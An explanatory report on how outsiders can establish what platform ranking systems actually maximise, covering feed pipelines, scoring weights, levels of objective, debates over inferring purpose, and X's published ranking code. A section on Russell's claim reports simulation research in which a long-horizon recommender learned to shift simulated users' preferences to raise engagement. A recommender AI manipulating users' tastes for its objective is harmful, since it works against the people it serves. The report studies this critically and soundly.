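# How to find out what large platforms' ranking systems actually maximise

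## How platforms rank content, and four meanings of "maximise"

A ranking system is software that scores and orders the items a platform could show a given person. Social networks use ranking systems to fill feeds, shops to order products, and search engines to order results. Platforms need them because they have far more items than a person could look through. Facebook (2021) reported that its News Feed had, on average, more than 1,000 posts per user per day to choose from. The company has to specify what makes one order better than another, and in practice it does so numerically.

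Which numbers a platform uses is a factual question, separate from which ones it ought to use. People outside the companies can investigate it with published code, internal documents, audits, experiments and statistical inference. One difficulty is that "maximise" can refer to a company's targets for the whole firm, for its teams, for individual software changes or for the formula that orders the feed. These targets can differ, so two people can give different answers about the same platform and both be right.

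### From the candidate pool to the finished feed

Companies keep most details of their ranking systems private, but the systems have similar general designs. *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, describes the design using company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough selection step then fetches the candidate pool, the limited set of items to be scored. A slower, more accurate model scores the pool, and a last step rearranges the top of the list.

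The candidate pool is small compared with what the platform holds. At Facebook, a lightweight model cut each person's available posts to about 500 before the main scoring began. The figure for Facebook's video tab is about 1,000, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public description of the software. According to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), Instagram's Explore page starts from billions of items, and only the best 100 reach the heaviest model. An item that misses the pool cannot appear, even if the final formula would have scored it highly.

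The early steps can also have their own objectives. On Explore, Meta trains the light model to predict which items the heavy model would rank near the top, so the two models' objectives are roughly aligned. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a different approach, tested in Brazil on the short-video app Kwai. Kwai added separate routes into the pool, each with a quota, for videos likely to hold attention, videos likely to attract shares and new videos with little history. It left the later ranking stages alone, so reading only the final formula would not have revealed the change. In a seven-day test, usage time per device rose by 0.37 per cent.

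For each item in the pool, the system predicts how the person would react to it. Most of the predictions concern engagement, meaning an action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or spending time viewing it. Some concern the lack of a reaction, such as the chance that someone will scroll past a post, which Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists. Engineers train the prediction models on past behaviour to make them accurate. Even when a model accurately predicts that someone will comment, the platform still has to decide whether the comment is desirable.

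That choice enters when the system combines the predictions into one score. The usual form is a weighted sum:

S = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₖ·pₖ

S is the score of one item for one person at one moment, and k is the number of reactions the system predicts. Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction if the person sees the item. Each w is a ranking weight, the number the platform multiplies that prediction by before adding it to the score. A weight can be negative, as it is for "see less" on Explore, and it can vary from person to person, as Facebook's did.

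Take two posts and three reactions, with invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and −20 for hiding the post. (X has published some of its real weights.)

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of hiding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.28 |
| A row about parking | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.37 |

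The post about the parking row ranks first. If an engineer halves the weight on comments, the photo scores 0.23 and the parking post scores 0.17, so the order flips although neither the posts nor the reader has changed. A reaction's influence on the score depends on its probability as well as its weight. A comment here has ten times the weight of a like, but likes contribute twice as much as comments to the photo's score because a like is much more probable. Doubling all three weights would not change the order.

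Thorburn and colleagues point out that no large platform scores on engagement alone. The weighted sum also includes terms for such things as the probability that an item is low-quality news. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube reward formula that multiplies several factors rather than simply adding them, and a model that estimates the value of a ranking over a longer stretch of viewing. The weighted sum is a good first guess about an unknown feed, but an investigator still has to check it.

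Platforms adjust the ranking after scoring the items. Facebook applied rules to prevent runs of similar items, such as one video after another. Explore can push down items that look harmful and keep posts by the same author from appearing in sequence. Advertisements generally come from a separate system with its own objective, as Meta states about its video tab. So the post in fourth place may not have the fourth-highest score, and an investigator who finds no revenue term in the formula learns little about how the company makes money from the page.

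### How engineers retune the system

Engineers judge most changes by A/B test, in which they give the new version to a random group of users and compare them with a similar group still on the old one. Explore alone has hundreds of adjustable numbers, including the ranking weights. One method Meta uses to set them is Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that tests values on live users, sometimes for more than a month. The engineers choose which numbers to vary, which metric to raise and how much loss to accept on other metrics.

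A search of this kind might arrive at weights of 10 for comments and 1 for likes because those weights did well on the goal metric, which may not appear in the formula. Nobody at the company has to believe that a comment is worth ten likes.

AI agents now do much of the retuning at some companies. *AgentX* (2026) reports that three agents at the Chinese video company Kuaishou produced 374 ideas in three weeks, of which 100 reached live tests and 10 qualified for full release. The YouTube system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten when engineers worked by hand. Its agents can rewrite the reward formula itself, while people supply the initial idea and review the results. A copy of a formula therefore goes out of date faster.

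Faster testing also produces more false gains. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) studies a similar system at NetEase's gaming-community app, where people still decide which changes go to live tests and which go to all users. It reports that when a lucky offline measurement becomes the standard for the next round, errors can accumulate and look like steady improvement. A long record of accepted changes is therefore good evidence of what a team was trying to raise, but weaker evidence of how much the team raised it.

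### Four levels of objective

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest vocabulary for this. It reports on a workshop of researchers and people with experience at large platforms, and distinguishes four meanings of "platforms maximise X". The last column below adds the kinds of evidence that can show what a platform maximises in each sense.

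| Level | What it settles | Typical metrics | Evidence that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goals | What counts as success for the firm or a large part of it | Daily active users, revenue, views of rule-breaking posts | Public statements, internal plans, testimony |
| Team goals measured against a holdout group | Whether six to twelve months of changes worked | Differences in daily users, views and quality | Internal reports, leaked or disclosed |
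| Launch criteria | Whether one change goes to everyone, usually after one to two weeks | Differences in clicks, views and quality | Launch records, engineering papers |
| Scoring formula | Which item goes above which for one person | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Published code, engineering papers, inference from recorded feeds |

A holdout group consists of users whom the company keeps on an older or simpler version to measure the effect of later changes.

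Facebook's penalties for clickbait show that the levels can differ in what they maximise. The company kept a random group of users on a version of the feed with fewer quality terms in the formula. The most important missing terms were the penalties for clickbait and for pages built to carry advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active than everyone else after one month, with about 0.4 per cent more views, but less active after two years. Under a launch rule based on a few weeks of views, the company would have dropped the penalties, while a team judged on a two-year comparison would have kept them. With the penalties, the formula gave up some predicted engagement in the short run, and users were more active later. "Facebook maximises engagement" is therefore false of the formula if engagement means only predicted clicks and likes, but close to true as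 a description of the long-run result.

Launch criteria can also differ within one company. Kuaishou has separate metrics for its consumption, live-streaming, shopping and advertising businesses. A change must improve the main metric by a minimum amount and pass a statistical test. The company also combines several business aims into one score, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh moderate damage to others, subject to review. Wang and colleagues report that YouTube's engineers deployed a change to the ranking model that raised the metric for one part of the site by 0.12 per cent but had no detectable effect on the metric for YouTube as a whole.

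Companies often aim for retention, meaning that people keep coming back to the platform, and measure it by, for example, daily active users. Participants in the 2024 workshop agreed that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, and several platforms had seen this in long-running holdout groups with roughly chronological feeds. The public numbers are mostly for time spent and views rather than retention. In experiments in 2020, time spent fell by about 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram when users got a roughly chronological feed for three months. Those users lost the whole production ranking, including its quality terms, so the drop does not measure how much the engagement terms alone contribute.

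Even a firm that cares only about retention has no easy way to find the right weights. Experiments would have to be large and long, and there are too many combinations of weights to test. Existing usage data are plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot differ in other ways from people who do not. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed solution to this problem. A weight may reflect a rough guess about retention or an old compromise that nobody has revisited, so an outsider who knows the company's goal still cannot deduce the formula.

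### Preferences, effects and distortions

Companies often say their ranking gives people what they want. This can refer to revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, or stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Engagement is a measure of revealed preferences, but behaviour can differ from what people actually prefer. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations among the reasons. Retention has the same weakness, though it measures behaviour over a longer period. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Jonathan Stray argued that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. That is a reasonable presumption, but it doesn't show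 how much they get or whether they would choose the same feed if asked.

Platforms also ask users about their preferences. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes a survey question about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Survey answers confirmed only 48.3 per cent of the videos that Meta's older rules had flagged as true interests. A new model raised that to 63.2 per cent, and its prediction now feeds into the final scoring formula. Meta judged the change a success partly because retention improved, so a measure of behaviour still helped to decide whether stated preferences stayed in the formula.

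The choice of survey question matters too. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions as predictors of whether a person would return the next day. Asking how likely people were to come back for similar posts raised prediction accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Asking whether a video was worth their time, or matched their interests, added nothing significant. The team then boosted videos with a high predicted score on the first question and penalised those with a low one. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by about 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large. Bakhshi and colleagues say that such a short test cannot establish longer-run value to users. A company that picks its survey questions by how well they predict return visits is still optimising for retention, even though "we rank by what users tell us" may accurately describe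 its formula.

This report also distinguishes between objectives, effects and distortions. An objective is a quantity that people or software use to choose between posts or between versions of the system. An effect is anything that happens because of the ranking, intended or not. A distortion is a systematic difference between what a ranking shows and a stated comparison. The term does not imply that the difference is bad. One common comparison is the chronological baseline, a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first.

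Suppose a formula puts a large weight on predicted shares. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which posts about the opposing political side got about twice as many shares as posts about the author's own side. Other things being equal, such a formula will rank attacks on opponents higher, even though it doesn't mention politics. Any extra exposure those posts get over the chronological baseline would be a distortion, and any change in readers' opinions would be an effect. Neither would show that hostility was one of the company's objectives.

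The same caution applies when a result favours the platform. In the 2020 experiments, Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent, so the ordinary ranking showed proportionally less of that material. But that ranking included quality terms as well as engagement terms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the engagement terms.

These differences determine what each method can show someone outside the company. An algorithm audit infers how a system works from its outputs under chosen or recorded inputs. It observes the combined effect of the whole pipeline, including the candidate pool, the formula and the later adjustments. It can establish a distortion, and with enough variation in the inputs it can narrow down the formula. An experiment that changes people's feeds can establish an effect. Published code can show the formula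 directly, but it seldom shows why anyone chose the weights. To learn the launch criteria and team goals, an investigator almost always needs documents or statements from people inside the company.

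## Stating the question so that evidence can answer it

Public criticisms of ranking systems usually make several claims at once. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI about a study of X's ranked For You feed, says that the algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest". This implies that the feed is meant to find what interests people and does so badly. If engineers had built it to collect replies, it could show exactly the same angry posts and be working as planned.

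An investigator can break the charge into statements that evidence could contradict:

- Posts that readers rate as angry take up a larger share of the For You feed than of the chronological baseline.
- The scoring formula gives positive weight to a reaction that angry posts attract more than other posts do.
- When researchers ask users about single posts, the users want fewer of the angry ones.

Any of these could be false while the other two are true. A testable version also specifies the page, the dates, the users, which of the four levels of objective it concerns, and what result would count against it.

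### Four questions that need separate answers

What a system maximises, what its makers intended, what effects it has and what it should maximise are different questions. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook, in 2017 and 2018, added "meaningful social interactions" to several of its recommendation systems as a proxy for well-being. Facebook intended to improve well-being, but the software could only count interactions. Whether people became better off is a question about effects, and Facebook had published no results on it when the paper appeared. No measurement of Facebook could settle whether a social network should aim at its users' well-being at all.

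What designers intend and what their software maximises are separate questions, and the early history of clickbait shows that the answer to one can be a poor guide to the other. Designers described their goal as relevance, but their systems often ranked by the chance of a click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles over good content. Designers later added dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the results, and then trained classifiers on examples of clickbait that people had labelled. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the systems' effects that the designers wanted clickbait. Stray and colleagues add that even designers often cannot tell which values their metrics represent, so even an honest statement of intention is weak evidence of what the software maximises.

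### What Hume's gap forbids

The fourth question differs in kind from the other three. The philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. The usual modern version is that purely factual premises do not entail a conclusion about what ought to be, so an argument for such a conclusion needs at least one premise that states a value.

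The argument "this ranking increases viewing time, so the company ought to change it" is incomplete without a second premise, such as "companies ought not to keep people watching longer than they would choose on reflection". Once both premises are written down, people can test the first with experiments and argue openly about the second.

Despite the gap between facts and values, facts matter to a value judgement once somebody has stated the value. Researchers can also study values as facts, for example by asking users what they want from a feed. They can test advice such as "if you want more people to return, reduce clickbait", because it is a factual claim about means and ends. Philosophers dispute how strict the gap is. John Searle argued in 1964 that from the fact that someone has promised to pay, it follows that they ought to pay. Critics replied that the practice of promising already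 contains the value premise his argument leaves unstated. An investigator can leave that dispute open and simply write the premise down.

People also make the reverse error of inferring from a bad outcome that somebody intended it. Words such as "bias" and "manipulation" make this error easy because they describe and condemn at once. The same difficulty arises when value judgements enter the measurements themselves.

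### Whether behaviour reveals purpose

If stated intentions are unreliable, an investigator might ignore them altogether. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, summed up this approach as "the purpose of a system is what it does", a phrase he had used since 1979. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. Beer (2002), in *What is cybernetics?*, called the phrase a statement of "bald fact" and a better place to start than good intentions or moral judgement. Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*, quotes a fuller wording, in which a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". "Impute" matters because it means that the observer assigns the purpose. In Beer's admittedly absurd example, he lived forty miles from a mainline station and concluded that the railway existed to discourage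 him from travelling.

People now use the slogan in two ways. Some take it as a rule of method, under which an investigator records what the system does before listening to what anyone says it is for. Others use it to infer motive. Anil Dash's essay *Systems* (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are "precisely what it was designed to do". An investigator studying a feed full of hostile posts would count the posts if following the rule of method, but would presume that the company wanted them if following Dash.

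The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in 2025 and answered his critics in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. He objects that every system does many things. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, and the slogan gives no reason to call one of these the purpose. In practice, Alexander argues, people choose whichever effect they like least. He also objects that a system can fall short of its purpose. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients isn't aiming to cure only two-thirds. Alexander argues that the hospital would eventually adopt a cheap change that raised its cure rate, and would reject one that brought the rate back down to 66 per cent. We could predict both decisions by assuming that it aims to cure as many patients as possible, but neither by assuming that it aims to cure two-thirds.

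Alexander also points out that the answer depends on what one counts as part of the system. An affordable-housing office may make homes slightly cheaper while the wider government makes them more expensive. Platforms are similar in that one team reduces clickbait while another sells advertisements beside it.

In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes…*, Aashish Reddy distinguishes goals, which are states of people's minds, from purposes, which belong to systems. An institution's founders, current leaders and staff may all want different things, so there may be no single intention to discover. Reddy thinks the slogan works where incentives produce the outcome, because the organisation could get a different outcome by changing its structure. It works less well where the task is simply hard, as with treating cancer, and there an observer has to study the structure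 directly. Other critics cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that purposes are best deduced from behaviour. Alexander accepts this for systems that nobody designed and that contain no people, which excludes all platforms.

In another reply, Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed asking whether a system would switch if it could keep the good effect and lose the bad one. Alexander found the test interesting but doubted that it suits organisations whose decisions are compromises. For example, a charity's board might be happy to cut the chief executive's salary, but the chief executive might object.

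Much of this disagreement is about the word "purpose". The two sides are close on the practical point, since Reddy also wants an account of how a system's behaviour would vary across conditions. The switch test can be made fairly concrete for a ranking system, because companies keep records of the changes they considered. Suppose a platform rejected a change that would have halved the number of hostile posts without measurably reducing retention or revenue. We would learn far more about the platform's objectives from that rejection than from the hostile posts themselves.

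### Computed objectives and as-if objectives

Reddy uses the examples of a thermostat and a bird's wing. Both seem to have a purpose when viewed from outside, but only the thermostat contains a target. It holds a target temperature and responds to deviations from it. The wing enables flight, though nobody designed it and nothing in it represents flight.

A ranking system *computes* an objective if it calculates a quantity and uses it to choose between items, or if its training procedure adjusts the model to raise that quantity. It behaves *as if* it had an objective if an observer could predict its outputs by assuming that it maximises a quantity that neither the software nor the company's procedures calculate.

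Feedback loops can make a system behave as if it had an objective that no part of it needs to calculate. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a recommender that learns that a user prefers one item to another. It then shows the preferred item more often, collects more data about it than about the alternative, and trains its next version on this uneven data. The recommendations can become biased even if the user's preferences never change. To an outsider, the system may appear to be working to narrow people's tastes.

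The cause of the narrowing affects what happens after a repair. If it comes from lopsided data, engineers could reduce it by mixing in some randomly chosen items, without changing the objective. If the objective itself rewards narrowness, the narrowing would return as soon as the random items stopped.

Before calling an objective "as-if", an investigator has to check how the company set the formula's weights, not just what the formula contains. A company that sets its weights by live experiments on retention is computing retention, even if the formula contains only likes and comments. Outputs alone are usually consistent with many as-if objectives, and the formal limits on telling these apart are a matter for statistical inference.

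### Six rival hypotheses

Most claims about what a large platform maximises amount to one of six hypotheses, or a mixture of them. A popular video that people open, watch to the end and come back for fits nearly all six, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The useful observations are those where the hypotheses predict different results. In many of these, the platform gives up some of one outcome to get more of another.

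| Hypothesis | Observation that would set it apart | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Items that many people open and quickly leave keep their high position | A viewing-time model that predicts poorly for new items |
| Viewing time | The company keeps a change that adds minutes per visit although fewer people return and satisfaction ratings fall | A short test that ended before the loss of users appeared |
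| Retention | The company keeps a change that permanently lowers clicks and minutes because more people return | A quality rule that happens to bring people back |
| Revenue | Of two orderings with equal clicks, minutes, return visits and ratings, the company keeps the one that earns more | A preference for popular items that also earn more |
| User satisfaction | The company keeps a change that improves users' ratings although minutes, return visits and revenue fall | A response to regulators or bad publicity |
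| Favour to certain speakers | Two accounts post the same text to similar audiences with the same predicted reactions, and one copy consistently ranks higher | A difference in the accounts' histories that the predictions do not capture |

An observation can support different hypotheses depending on its timing. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. YouTube kept the change, which is evidence against clicks being its main goal. This doesn't show whether the main goal was viewing time or retention, because YouTube added viewing time to the formula and reported a gain in retention.

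YouTube later lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, with results like those of Facebook's clickbait penalties. Viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. The company seemed at three weeks to be giving up viewing time for quality, but after three months the pursuit of viewing time explained the decision equally well.

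Several hypotheses can also be partly true at the same level. A company that cares about both revenue and retention will trade one for the other at some rate, so asking how many return visits it would give up for one per cent more revenue is better than asking which of the two it maximises.

### A worked example: do recommenders make people predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made one of the best-known claims about recommenders in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks learns to change users' preferences, as well as finding what they like, because it can show more predictable users items they are likely to click. He also argued that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes.

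This is a claim about what systems have learned to do, so it is testable. At least three things must be true.

1. The objective counts rewards across many sessions. Otherwise a change in someone's preferences that pays off next month adds nothing to the score today.
2. Recommendations change preferences, and some of these changes make clicks more frequent as well as easier to predict. A person who predictably clicks on nothing is of no use to a system that maximises clicks.
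3. The system can find the strategy with the data and the learning method it has.

The first condition has a simple mathematical form. In reinforcement learning, a way of training software to choose actions that raise total reward over time, the objective is usually a discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts.

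Suppose, with invented numbers, that video A has a 0.30 chance of a click and doesn't change the viewer's tastes, so the chance stays at 0.30 in each of the next nine sessions. Video B has only a 0.25 chance, but it shifts the viewer's tastes so that the chance in each later session is 0.35. A myopic system chooses A. With γ = 1, A yields 3.00 expected clicks over the ten sessions and B yields 3.40, so a system given these numbers would choose B. B is the better choice whenever γ is above about one half. Maximising the formula can therefore favour changing the viewer's tastes, even though the formula has no term for them.

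#### Do the objectives span many sessions?

YouTube's published work gives a mixed picture of what its recommender system maximises. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe a production system trained to maximise cumulative reward over a sequence of interactions. They framed the aim as users' long-term satisfaction and used signals such as clicks and watch time as indicators of it. The system helped to generate the pool of candidate videos, and other models set the final order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the system's main metric was the time users spent watching videos.

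*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a test of an alternative to YouTube's ranker, which was still myopic. The researchers replaced the score for immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement across later visits, up to a maximum number of days, and kept the other terms. They discounted later engagement by the time between visits. For three weeks they gave this version to a small fraction of users, whose sessions had more engagement time than the control group's. Russell's first condition was therefore false of YouTube's ordinary ranker in 2019 but true of the experimental one.

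Longer horizons have since become more common. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) applies reinforcement learning directly to retention, which depends on later visits. But *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Makeev and colleagues, 2026) optimises over a single session, which is too short for Russell's argument. An investigator therefore has to establish each system's horizon separately, because the term "reinforcement learning" in an engineering paper doesn't show how long the horizon is.

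#### Do recommendations change preferences?

The second condition is hard to test with ordinary usage data. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out at least three explanations for why someone clicks on more and more of one kind of video. The system may have learned what the person already liked, it may have changed the person's behaviour in ways that raise its score, or the person may have changed for other reasons.

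*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looked for a trace of such influence in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It tested a slightly different theory from Russell's, that companies have a commercial incentive to make it hard for users to change their preferences, whether or not any algorithm learns this on its own. Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which tracks a user's ratings in one category, such as thrillers. A change of preference is counted when these ratings go from unusually high to unusually low, compared with the user's own recent ratings. The barrier is the sum of the ratings in between, weighted by how well each book fits the category. A higher barrier means the user had to give more evidence before the change registered.

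The barrier rose significantly over the two decades, after adjustments for user activity and for differences between users and categories. But the measure could be calculated only for people who rated many books and then changed, which left 50,626 users out of about 15 million. Rystrøm also had data on ratings but not on recommendations, and had no comparison group that shopped without recommendations. Changes in Amazon's catalogue, or in who rated books, could have contributed to the trend. The study is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that recommendations made anyone's tastes harder to change.

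#### Could a system find the strategy?

The main evidence on the third condition comes from simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) models artificial users whose preferences drift in response to what they see. These users chose less randomly when their preferences fell in either of two regions, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The researchers then trained one recommender by reinforcement learning over a long horizon and another that was myopic.

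The long-horizon recommender moved users far from their starting preferences and concentrated them in one region. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues also scored the chosen items by the preferences users had held at the start. On that measure the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99, so the items that engaged users after their preferences shifted would have had almost no value to them before. When the researchers added a penalty for moving users away from their original or "natural" preferences, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by starting preferences rose to 6.21.

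This shows that a learning system can find the strategy in an environment that rewards it. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that real settings may lack this property. They also separate two tasks that Russell's claim combines: estimating how a recommender would shift preferences, and judging whether the shift is unwanted. They write that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful in its publicity. It announced that the study had revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" people's preferences, beliefs and mood, although the experiment involved no real users and no platform's recommender.

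The myopic recommender also pushed users towards the same region, though much less, and it had no way of valuing a future change in their preferences. This is as-if manipulation. Evidence that a feed changes people's tastes would therefore not justify the common inference that the system had learned to change them for later gain.

In YouTube's 2019 simulations, users' interests also shifted with what they watched, and a recommender could gain by steering them towards topics with better videos. The best long-horizon method beat random recommendations by 9.7 per cent, and the myopic method beat them by 4.5 per cent. The researchers attributed the gain to higher-quality videos, which made sessions longer. Long-horizon training can raise engagement without making anyone more predictable, so the increase in the live test is weak support for Russell's claim.

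Learning is also harder on real platforms. Chen and colleagues could not immediately control what users saw while their model trained. The model learned from logs collected every few hours, most of them produced by other recommenders. They corrected for the mismatch between the logged choices and the new model's choices, but only for the current recommendation, because correcting for the whole later sequence would have made the estimates very noisy. A strategy that works only after a long, consistent series of recommendations is hard to detect in such data. This may be becoming less of an obstacle, since the 2026 method from Matveev and colleagues corrects for several steps.

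The published evidence supports the claim that some recommenders have objectives they could score higher on by changing users, and that a system can learn to change users in a simulation built to reward it. Russell's claim is broader. A platform could test it by randomly assigning people to a long-horizon or a myopic ranker for several months and then showing both groups the same varied set of items. If Russell is right, the long-horizon group's choices should be easier to predict from equal amounts of data, and that group should click on more of the items. If they click more only while their own ranker is choosing the items, better matching is the more likely explanation.

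## Reading published ranking code and engineering papers

Source code is the most direct evidence of a scoring formula. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Each release was incomplete, and people have misread even the published parts.

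### Four releases of X's code

Twitter published the first version of its ranking code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how it handled a request. The software gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model narrowed the pool, a neural network called the Heavy Ranker predicted the user's reactions to each post, and a weighted sum of those predictions set the order. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, points out that the release lacked the data, the features and the trained model. The release did include the ranking weights, which Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in a readme file.

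Anyone who cites that file needs to record the date. CSMaP reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, while Li and Gao give weights of 13.5 for a reply and 1 for a retweet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the file had already changed once since the release, which probably explains the difference. Engadget still gave 27 in 2026. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to keep the code current, but Social Media Today reports that X did not.

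X published the source code for a new ranking system on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A copy of the repository's description, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, explains that the ranking model was now a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* reproduces part of the scoring function, which multiplies the predictions for 18 user actions by named constants, such as the reply weight, and adds the results. X withheld the values of the constants "for security reasons", so readers could see that replies counted, but not whether they counted for more than likes.

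The release of 15 May 2026 added more of the code around the formula but still left out the numerical weights. *x algorithm*, a copy of X's notes, lists code for placing advertisements, classifying posts and fetching information such as which users follow each other. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, quotes X's statement that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

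X finally added them on 13 August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that the release also included filters and the model's configuration, and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. X also began letting regular posters download a file that shows any labels X has put on their account or posts.

### What the weights multiply

Most of the August figures below come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the repository with the help of AI. Other readings agree with it where they overlap. Li and Gao also give 5 for a reply, and Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link is worth 40 times a like. Mick, an X user who reads each release, gives the August figure for "not interested" in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces the fuller 2023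 list and credits X's own file.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | No such term | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quoting the post | No such term | 5 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | No such term | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for negative feedback in general | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Li and Gao mention changes only to the reply and quote weights, which suggests that a repost kept its 2023 weight of 1. The largest positive weight in 2023 was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

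The cut in the reply weight is enough to reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the model predicts that a reader has a 0.20 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B, it predicts a 0.06 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply.

| Post | Score with a reply weight of 5 | Score with a reply weight of 13.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 |
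| B | 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 | 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30 |

Post A comes first under the 2026 weights and post B under the 2023 reply weight.

The weights multiply a particular viewer's predicted chances of liking or reporting a post, not the number of likes or reports. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which many people repeated soon after the August release, is therefore wrong. They got that figure by dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. If the model gives a viewer a 0.10 chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.05. The report term would cancel that only if the predicted chance of a report reached about 1 in 4,700. The formula subtracts no fixed amount when somebody reports the post. JOPR notes that reports could still matter by other routes, such as moderation or the data that X uses to train the model.

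Li and Gao's account of the 2023 code shows that its weights, like the new version's, multiplied predicted probabilities. Experts get this wrong too. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the 2023 version scored posts by how many likes and shares they had received, and that only the new one used predictions.

According to comments in X's code, the large weights on rare actions partly make up for how seldom people take them. Li and Gao's data allow a rough check. They used a collection of 40 million election-related posts from 2024, in which the average post drew 39.35 likes and 3.81 replies. Multiplying these averages by the August weights gives 19.7 for likes and 19.1 for replies, so the two contribute almost equally. With the 2023 reply weight, replies would come to 51.4. These results suggest that the ten-to-one ratio mostly offsets the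 rarity of replies, though the counts come from one subject area and X's own predictions may differ.

### What changes the order after the sum

The August code contains several adjustments that engineers set by hand, although X has talked about removing heuristics. JOPR describes five that run in sequence after the weighted sum.

1. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the software squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero. Bad posts keep their order among themselves but fall below all the others.
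2. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
3. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 per cent.
4. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score. So do replies and reposts from followed accounts.
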